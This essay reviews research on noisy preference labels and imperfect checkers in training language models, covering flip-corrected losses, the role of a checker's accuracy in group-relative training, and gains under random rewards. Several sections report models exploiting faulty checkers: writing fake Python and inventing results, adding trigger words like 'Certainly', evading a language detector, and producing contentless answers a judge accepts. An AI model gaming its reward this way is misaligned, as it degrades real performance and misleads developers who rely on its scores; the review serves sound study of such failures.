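In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 0% and 50% of 160,800 training labels from HH-RLHF and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) as reward models. The average margin, the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, it was down 17.4 points, to chance.

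Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise. But a model that exactly matched the frequencies in the labels would lose at least half its margin once 25% of the labels were flipped. Gemma's scores apparently stayed further apart than the noisy labels justified, so its higher figure may partly reflect overconfidence.

The rankings of many individual pairs also changed, even though accuracy held steady. After training with 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. About 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Some of them would probably occur between any two training runs.

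The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. According to Wu, this is because close pairs supply much of what a reward model learns. Gao and colleagues found no such difference, but they only made errors more common on close pairs, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group.

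Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. Without added flips, choosing raised that score by 0.335, but with 50% of labels flipped, it did no better than picking at random. Yet each reward model's scores for its own choices kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The rise is unavoidable because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

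In another experiment, 50 people chose between chatbot answers, and Wu sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had picked it. They didn't object in 91% of 200 such cases, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many of the choices reflected weak preferences, but the 91% isn't a flip rate, since ordinary labelling doesn't swap answers. The participants also agreed with the HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If both sources were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 67% of the time.

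### Why scores drift towards length

Even with the original labels, Wu's reward model gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.16 between score and length. The correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped and fell back to 0.15 with 50% flipped, but by then the scores were much closer together. The rank correlation, which ignores how far apart scores are, was 0.39 with 50% flipped. Wu compares this with the original 0.16, but the two are different measures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the link with length grew.

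At moderate flip rates, the labels still contain information about both quality and length. Flips weaken both signals by the same factor but don't reduce the random error in the model's estimates. Length differs between most pairs and is easy to detect, so a model can still learn to prefer longer responses when the labels are too noisy for it to learn subtler qualities.

At 50% flips, the labels contain no information about the answers, but the scores still can't be random because a reward model calculates each one from the text, using features it learned before this training began. Similar texts therefore get similar scores. Random labels push these features up or down by chance, and the features that vary most, such as length, have the greatest effect on the final ranking.

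Random labels favour neither longer nor shorter answers, so they don't explain why longer answers scored higher. If longer answers score higher in every training run, the cause must be the original network or the training setup. Either way, a language model trained to raise these scores would tend to write longer answers.

### A loss that corrects for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, she can change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that the errors cancel on average. Let z be the score of the answer that the label favours minus the score of the other. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is L(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), and reversing the label changes it to L(−z). She wants a corrected loss C whose average over flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. If z is the gap in the correct direction, that means

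(1 − f) C(z) + f C(−z) = L(z)

(1 − f) C(−z) + f C(z) = L(−z)

Solving the two equations gives

C(z) = [(1 − f) L(z) − f L(−z)] / (1 − 2f)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this correction to DPO and to reward models. At 45% flips, the two terms have weights of 5.5 and −4.5. For a gap of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is reversed. The corrected values are −4.19 and 5.81. Their average, weighted by probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label, so the correction removes the bias. But the two values are 10 apart instead of 1, which makes the variance 100 times as large. Averaging out the added noise therefore takes about 100 times as many labels, consistent with the inverse-square law.

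The correction also rewards memorization more strongly. Because L(z) − L(−z) equals −z, the corrected loss at 45% flips is the ordinary loss minus 4.5z. When a pair has a single label, a model can lower this loss without limit by widening the gap toward whichever response the label favors. Several labels on the same pair would counteract one another, but preference data often have only one label per pair.

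The correction restores the size of the gaps. With enough labels, the ordinary loss also ranks the better answer first at any uniform flip rate below 50%, so a test based on rankings may show little benefit.

### Do corrections help in practice?

In their own tests, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small language model, to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them with flipped labels. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on correct labels.

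Nishimori and colleagues found no such gain, even though their correction used the exact share of labels they had flipped. The table shows win rates.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Corrected for flip rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

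The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), belongs to a family of losses for which L(z) + L(−z) is constant. If labels are flipped at rate f, the average loss becomes (1 − 2f) L(z) plus a constant, so the best model is the same at every flip rate below 50% and the developer doesn't need to know the rate. However, this loss recovers only the order of rewards, not their sizes. It also did somewhat better with no added flips, so resistance to flips can't explain its whole advantage.

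The difference was greater in a test where reward models learned to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. With 40% of 10,000 labels flipped, accuracy was 58.3% with the ordinary loss and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss, so the labels contained more information than the ordinary loss extracted. These reward models trained for a hundred passes through the data, which gave them many chances to memorize the flipped labels, while the language models trained for only one pass.

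Two simpler remedies did little against random flips in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Keeping the model closer to its starting point didn't help and sometimes did harm. Discarding close pairs helped only when errors were concentrated in those pairs. The researchers also identified the close pairs using the model that had supplied the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

Some newer methods try to identify individual wrong labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave out labels that conflict with those of similar answers. They tested this on ratings whose errors depended on content. On one data set, HelpSteer, ordinary training explained 8.7% of the variation in the true labels. A standard correction based on estimated error rates raised this to 11.6%, and leaving out the conflicting labels raised it to 30.8%.

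*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison its own weight, which can reverse the label if the model strongly disagrees with it. When 10% to 30% of the labels were flipped, the language model's win rate didn't fall as flips increased, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained without added flips. The method may therefore also have corrected errors in the original data.

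However, Luo and colleagues prove that a single label reveals little about whether it was flipped. If the true reward gap is d and half of labels are flipped, even a learner that knows the gap will misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 45% for a gap of 0.2. These methods can catch errors on pairs with a clear winner, but not on close ones.

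### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

If an answer wins a share q of the labels and the developer assumes a flip rate g, the corrected loss is lowest when the model predicts a preference probability of (q − g)/(1 − 2g) for that answer. If the true reward gap is 1 and the true flip rate is 45%, the better answer wins 52.3% of the labels.

| Assumed flip rate | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 |
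| 40% | 0.47 |
| 45% | 1.0 |
| 47% | 2.0 |
| 48% | grows without limit |

Near chance, overestimating the flip rate by three percentage points is enough to make the estimate diverge. Overestimating it matters much less when labels are good. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 15%, the estimated gap is about 1.2.

Real flip rates are hard to measure. For HH-RLHF, Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates from 10% to 40% and got the best results with 10%. Wu puts the rate at 10% to 15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the annotators. The same agreement would imply a rate of about 25% if both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors. Pan and colleagues used a program that flagged 39% of the labels as suspicious. But they seem to have treated each answer separately as good or bad, which would inflate the figure because the preferred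 answer to one question can be worse than the rejected answer to another.

The experiments' stated flip rates are also lower than the true share of wrong labels, because the original data already contains errors. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30% at random brings the total to 40% rather than 55%, since some flips correct labels that were already wrong.

No single flip rate is right for every pair if some pairs are harder to judge than others. If the flip rate is 5% on half of the pairs and 45% on the rest, correcting them all for the average of 25% makes small reward gaps 1.8 times their true size in the first group and a fifth of their true size in the second. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a flip probability for each pair from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model's own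 scores are. A label with an estimated flip probability of 50% then has no influence on training. But the estimates come from the same labels and model, so they are unlikely to reveal a mistake that looks like a genuine preference, such as raters' consistent liking for longer answers.

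## Do noisy rewards only slow reinforcement learning, or change where it ends?

Preference labels stay the same while a model trains on them, but in reinforcement learning the checker scores new answers at every step, so its past errors influence which answers it scores next. Theory predicts that random errors mostly slow training. Errors that the model can learn to cause are more dangerous because they can ruin training even if the checker is highly accurate at the start.

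### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Rad and colleagues derive the prediction about random errors for group-relative training, which calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their simplest model has one question, a very large group of answers and two kinds of answer, right and wrong. The share of wrong answers is p.

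1. Right answers pass at the true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false-positive rate (FPR). Youden's index J is TPR − FPR, so the checker passes a share q = TPR − Jp of all answers.
2. The scores have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage is (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ for a right answer and (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ for a wrong one. The gap between them is J/σ.
3. The update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) is small when nearly all answers are of one kind, because there is then little to compare.
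4. A small change in log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

With η as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, this gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

As long as the language model writes both right and wrong answers, J is the only factor that can be zero or negative. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the share only drifts by chance. If J is below zero, the share grows until almost all answers are wrong. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition because the outcome changes abruptly at J = 0. In the mathematical model, a checker with a J of 0.01 eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, while one with a J of −0.01 leads to complete failure.

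How much a weak checker slows training depends on the question. Compared with a perfect checker, one with a J of 0.1 makes training ten times slower on a question the model gets right half the time, and about 50 times slower on one it gets right one time in a hundred. A perfect checker's scores barely vary on the harder question, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies each rare pass. A checker that is 55% accurate passes about half of all answers, so the standard deviation of its scores stays near one half and its rare correct passes are not magnified in this way.

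### Ten times the steps, a hundred times the labels

The averaged model seems to contradict the inverse-square law. Cutting J to a tenth makes learning ten times slower in the model, but under the law it cuts the information in each verdict to a hundredth.

The averaged model assumes groups so large that random errors cancel within each step, but real groups often contain only four to eight answers. Each update therefore has an average part, which is proportional to J, and a random part, which barely shrinks as J falls. Over n updates, the sum of the average parts grows in proportion to Jn, and the sum of the random parts in proportion to √n. The number of updates needed to make the direction clear therefore grows as 1/J².

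Suppose half of the answers to a question are right. Over n verdicts, the measured gap between the pass rates of right and wrong answers averages J, with a standard error of about 1/√n. If J is 0.1, the measured gap has the right sign 95% of the time after about 270 verdicts, the same number needed to settle one pair with raters who are right 55% of the time.

Training with a 51% accurate checker (J = 0.02) takes ten times as many steps to move the model as far as training with a 60% accurate one (J = 0.2). Random changes also build up over the longer run. To keep them as small as with the 60% checker, a developer must either make the groups ten times as large, or make each update a tenth of the size and take 100 times as many steps instead of ten. Either way, she needs 100 times as many verdicts, which can be spread over many questions if the questions teach the same skill.

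Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, the chance changes in gene frequencies that are largest in small populations. The typical size of the randomness shrinks with the square root of the group size.

### A test with a deliberately noisy checker

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems and groups of eight answers. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results, supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers then flipped these verdicts at chosen rates. The table gives accuracy on new problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, accuracy was 12.8%.

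| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory, but the runs don't show that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy. They stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were well behind the clean one. The lowest positive J in the table is 0.3, which with symmetric errors means the rewards are correct 65% of the time, noticeably above chance.

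The two checkers with a J of 0.3 gave different results. In the formula, speed depends on J/σ, and σ is smaller for the strict checker when most answers are wrong. At 12.8% accuracy, learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with the strict checker as with the lenient one, which is consistent with the result. Rad and colleagues relate the difference to their predictions for late training, but those predict faster learning with the lenient checker. The share of wrong answers should eventually fall as 1/t² if the checker never rejects right answers, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Learning with a strict checker may therefore be faster at first but slower near the end.

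The fall to 0.2% is surprisingly steep for a J of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing model writes longer answers that hit the length limit. These answers automatically score zero, which may lower J further.

### How much random error larger runs tolerate

Some models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and flipped the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of them. With correct rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. It peaked at 72.0% when rewards were flipped for 40% of the training problems, and training collapsed at 50%.

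That loss is small for a J of 0.2, but much of the gain may have been easy to get. When Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking the answers, the same model reached 70.2% before its performance fell. So a high score on this test doesn't show that the verdicts delivered much information.

Llama 3.1 8B was far more fragile. Its score fell to zero when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although a J of 0.4 should only slow learning. They attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, since the model also did much worse than Qwen with correct rewards. Unstable training may also contribute. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained the same Llama model to write short Python programs. With correct rewards, its score peaked at 65.8% but ended at 50.5%. With rewards flipped for 10% of groups, it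 peaked at 65.1%.

In most of their runs, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and tested it on 90 others. At flip rates up to 20%, its average score late in training was within one percentage point of the clean runs, and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The drop was clear at 40%, where the model at its best solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% for clean runs. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded was unchanged, so the model could evidently still write correct programs, but less reliably.

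Part of the improvement may have come from formatting. Answers without a proper code block received a penalty that the researchers never flipped, so the model had one reliable source of feedback at every noise level.

Other experiments found larger losses. In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a checker separate false-positive and false-negative rates. Gupta and Joshi report that training without a correction lowered final scores and could damage unrelated abilities. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's score on a test of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. They also report that in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

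The training setup may explain part of the largest losses. That study trained for a fixed number of passes, penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, and omitted clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy score by about 6 points.

### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

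Plesner and colleagues also found that noise did more harm when it was applied to each answer separately. Each problem had three tests, and an answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. The table shows the best scores when each unit had a 10% chance of being flipped.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All results for a group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
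| One test, for every answer in a group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All three tests for one answer | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Each test result separately | 85.4% | 87.5% |

All four kinds of noise flip the same share of results on average. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern is the same for both models. A possible reason is that flipping a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so at a flip rate f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the correct one for every question.

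Flipping verdicts separately also increases the spread of scores within a group, and dividing by this larger spread weakens the signal. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is right. With correct pass-or-fail verdicts, its advantage is 2.65. With 10% noise, its average advantage falls to 2.12 if whole groups flip and to 1.86 if answers flip separately.

Hard questions pose another problem, because all eight answers may be wrong. Correct verdicts are then identical, and the model learns nothing from them. Flipping all eight verdicts together leaves them identical. If each verdict flips independently, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer passes. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would.

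Lv and colleagues expected the opposite. They flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought flipping each answer's reward separately would only slow training. The difference may come from their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. With PPO, separate errors within a question can partly cancel, whereas a whole-question flip pushes every answer to that question the wrong way.

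### A penalty can fix a lower endpoint

"Rate, not fate" also depends on nothing limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs become less like those of the starting model. Training then settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty, so a weaker reward signal leaves the model closer to where it started.

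El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors make this endpoint strictly worse than with correct rewards, though still better than the starting model if J is positive. In their analysis, training settles where

log-odds of a right answer = starting log-odds + J / (βσ)

Here β is the weight of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the scores at the endpoint. Suppose the model starts at 20% accuracy and β is 0.1. It ends at practically 100% with a perfect checker, 65% with a 55% accurate checker, and 27% with a 51% accurate one. Training longer doesn't raise these accuracies. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own model, which is why they left the penalty out of their experiment.

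A developer could lower β in proportion to J, but random errors could then carry the model further from its starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues instead correct the rewards using estimated error rates. The usual correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each score and divides by J. Group-relative training would undo both operations when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so El Mansouri and colleagues apply their correction after that step, as do Cai and colleagues.

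If the error rates are the same for every question, such a correction mainly makes the updates larger. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in learning rate. Larger updates can compensate for a penalty or a short training run, but they also magnify the random part of each update. With real reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code.

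### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors can change the outcome even without a penalty. Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with exact answers, and built a specific fault into each checker. The table shows accuracy on new questions after 500 training steps. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen3 1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3 7B.

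| What the checker gets wrong | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
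| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random reward errors mostly delayed learning, although one kind still left OLMo 13.5 points behind. Rejecting a common format did little harm because the models learned to avoid that format.

When the checker passed near misses, the model soon learned to get close to the right answer. By about step 50, the checker passed almost every wrong answer, so all the answers in a group had the same score and training plateaued. Training also plateaued when the checker passed answers with the word "Certainly", as the model put the word at the start of mostly sound reasoning.

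With "python", accuracy collapsed. The model began writing Python-like code that it couldn't run and inventing the result, which replaced reasoning that had often given the right answer.

### Which triggers do the most damage

Egashira and colleagues measure how a trigger is linked to correctness by its conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the four true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a phrase appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.33. If it appears only in one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −1.

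They then trained 51 models, each with a checker that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The outcome depended mainly on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the model used it before training. These four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
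| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first phrase comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering. The second phrase was about as strong a sign of a wrong answer, but it was less common. Right answers seldom contained it, so it faded before it could do harm. The last two phrases tended to appear in right answers and spread along with them, until nearly every answer passed and learning stalled.

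Gupta and Joshi summarize this by saying that damage follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The product helps separate the first two phrases, at −0.017 and −0.008. But it isn't a general scale of damage, because "add the first", at +0.011, ended with lower accuracy than "let me verify". The sign of the conditional advantage affects what kind of failure occurs, and the frequency affects whether the model ever produces the trigger. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", so that fault had no effect on it.

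Length was harder to exploit. A checker that passed any answer within a certain length range usually only delayed training. It did more damage when the range was wider or near 300 tokens, about the length the model wrote anyway.

### Why the initial J is a poor predictor

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which ten contain a trigger phrase. One of those ten is right, as are 19 of the other 90. A checker that passes every right answer and every answer containing the phrase will pass nine of the 80 wrong answers, which gives it a J of 0.89. By that measure, it is much better than a checker that passes every right answer and a random half of the wrong ones, which has a J of 0.5.

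Answers with the phrase always pass, while only 21% of the others do. If training could adjust the probability of each answer separately, right answers without the phrase would become more common too. But training changes habits that affect many answers, and using a phrase is easier to learn than arithmetic. If the model comes to use the phrase every time and its accuracy in those answers doesn't change, only 10% of its answers will be right. Every answer will pass, so J will be zero and the scores will contain no signal that could undo the habit.

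Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at first, but training with it produced a less accurate model, perhaps because it taught the model to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

A poor initial J can also be misleading. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all the right answers and had a J close to zero. Training still worked after a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that caused the language detector to make errors.

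Randomness can make a systematic error less harmful. When "python" triggered a pass only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped using the trigger, probably because a model that is right more than half the time passes more often by trying to solve the problem. Adding some correct verdicts can also help. With a perfect checker on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect checker on every second step.

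### Faulty tests that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues designed their faults to be easy to study. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined faults that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs. Unlike random flips, these errors repeat, because the same wrong program passes every time.

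Zhang recorded the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, then trained two groups of models on the same 250 problems. One group received rewards from the original tests, and the other from a newer set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. Each group had five runs of 400 steps.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, the models trained with better tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat any gap below 1.5 points as acceptably small.

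The result is reassuring, but both sets of models gained only about 2 points on the new problems, so a gap of 0.75 would be more than a third of the gain. The models were also small and the runs were short.

The details suggest why the false passes did so little damage. Their share of the rewards did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. The wrong programs had no common trigger that a model could carry from one problem to another. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. When a right program and a wrong one that passes are in the same group, they get equal scores, so the wrong one gains no advantage over the right one. However, in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one pass, every passing program was wrong.

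Better tests may still matter on the problems most prone to false passes. In an exploratory analysis of the new problems of this kind, models trained with better tests scored 1.6 points higher, but this result did not clearly replicate in two other model families.

A small check before training predicted which problems would have the most frequent false passes. For each problem, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. The rank correlation between this measure and the problem's share of false passes during training was 0.80.

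### What decides the outcome

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that most of the apparent contradictions among them come from comparing different kinds of error. Random errors mainly delay learning. False passes that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger, such as those in Zhang's study, tend to reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Within each kind, the error rate affects how much harm the errors do.

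The model and the training setup also help explain why similar noise produced different results. A strong model may recover from random errors that ruin a weaker one, but it may also be better at finding faults in the reward to exploit. A short run or a KL penalty can turn slower learning into permanently lower performance.

Real checkers differ in which mistakes they make. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones (J = 0.90), while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones (J = 0.50). If these errors were random, training with the judge would mainly be slower. But several studies found that models learned to produce answers with no useful content that a judge accepted. In one study, this happened in five of ten runs.

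In another study in the review, judges with 81% accuracy or lower left a model worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. An 81% accurate judge whose errors were purely random and symmetric would have a J of 0.62 and should have helped. If a judge's errors follow a pattern the model can learn, near-chance feedback from that judge could therefore be much less useful than its bit count suggests.

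A checker's errors can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. To keep J above zero with the stronger model, the checker would have to pass more than 83% of right answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward.

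The evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. There are also few tests of random error close to chance. Lv and colleagues, for instance, tested flip rates of 40% and 50% but nothing in between, so their results don't show whether a 55% accurate checker would have been good enough.

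## Does improvement under random rewards show that information got through?

A model can improve during training even when its rewards contain no information about which answers are right. An experiment with a 55% accurate checker may therefore appear to succeed for reasons unrelated to the checker.

The best-known example is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used group-relative training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems before training, and the table shows how much its score rose after 300 steps.

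| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The same, but only on problems where that answer was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

With coin-flip rewards, every answer had a 50% chance of a reward whatever it contained, so the mutual information between reward and correctness was zero. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that correctness can't influence such training. Two runs with the same coin flips and sampled answers but different answer keys would produce the same model, because training doesn't use the key. The 21.4-point improvement must therefore have come from something other than information about correctness in the rewards.

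### A habit that raised the score

Qwen2.5-Math often solves a problem by writing a Python program and then predicting its output, since it can't run code. Before training, it did this on 65% of MATH-500 problems. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of problems it solved this way to as much as 95.6%. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that change alone would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain.

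Shao and colleagues then made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no useful coding habit. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the researchers found that Qwen scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with its default prompt.

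The starting score of 49.4% therefore understated what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least improve the score more than better prompting does, since prompting requires no training.

OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models mostly stayed level or got worse under coin-flip rewards. The difference fits the view that improvement depends mostly on a model's prior knowledge, but it doesn't explain why coin-flip rewards would favour code over words.

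### Does clipping favour existing habits?

One proposed cause is clipping, the safeguard against large updates, which works on one token at a time:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, and the algorithm updates the model on them, often several times.
2. If a rewarded token has become more than 20% more likely since the model wrote it, the algorithm stops pushing it up. If an unrewarded token has become more than 20% less likely, the algorithm stops pushing it down.
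3. The limits are proportional. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops the push, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.
4. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can reach its lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore stops some downward pushes on very likely tokens and no upward ones, so random pushes no longer cancel.

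The model's strongest habits would then grow stronger whatever the rewards were. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, 650 steps of training produced no consistent rise in accuracy or code use. Some runs improved and others declined, apparently by chance. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and say these gains may not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

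Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with the same model, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. A Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, although its training collapsed soon afterwards. It made similar gains with clipping. Mao and colleagues also saw gains in a set of runs where clipping never took effect.

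Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because under coin-flip rewards the ordinary part points in a random direction each time and mostly cancels out, while a consistent bias adds up. If the whole correction always pointed the same way, it would catch up after about 300 updates (17 squared). The runs without clipping show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it may make one more likely.

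Their own explanation is that accurate models lose less when rewards are random. Suppose a model writes G answers, of which c are right. With correct rewards, the right answers together receive c(G − c)/G more than they would if every answer got the group's average reward. Random rewards remove that advantage on average. In a group of 16, the advantage is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are.

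But on average they remove all of it, so nothing pushes either model towards right answers. The argument is better at explaining why training is steadier for accurate models than why their scores rise.

### Memorized test questions

Qwen may also have seen the test questions in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any question exactly.

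The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

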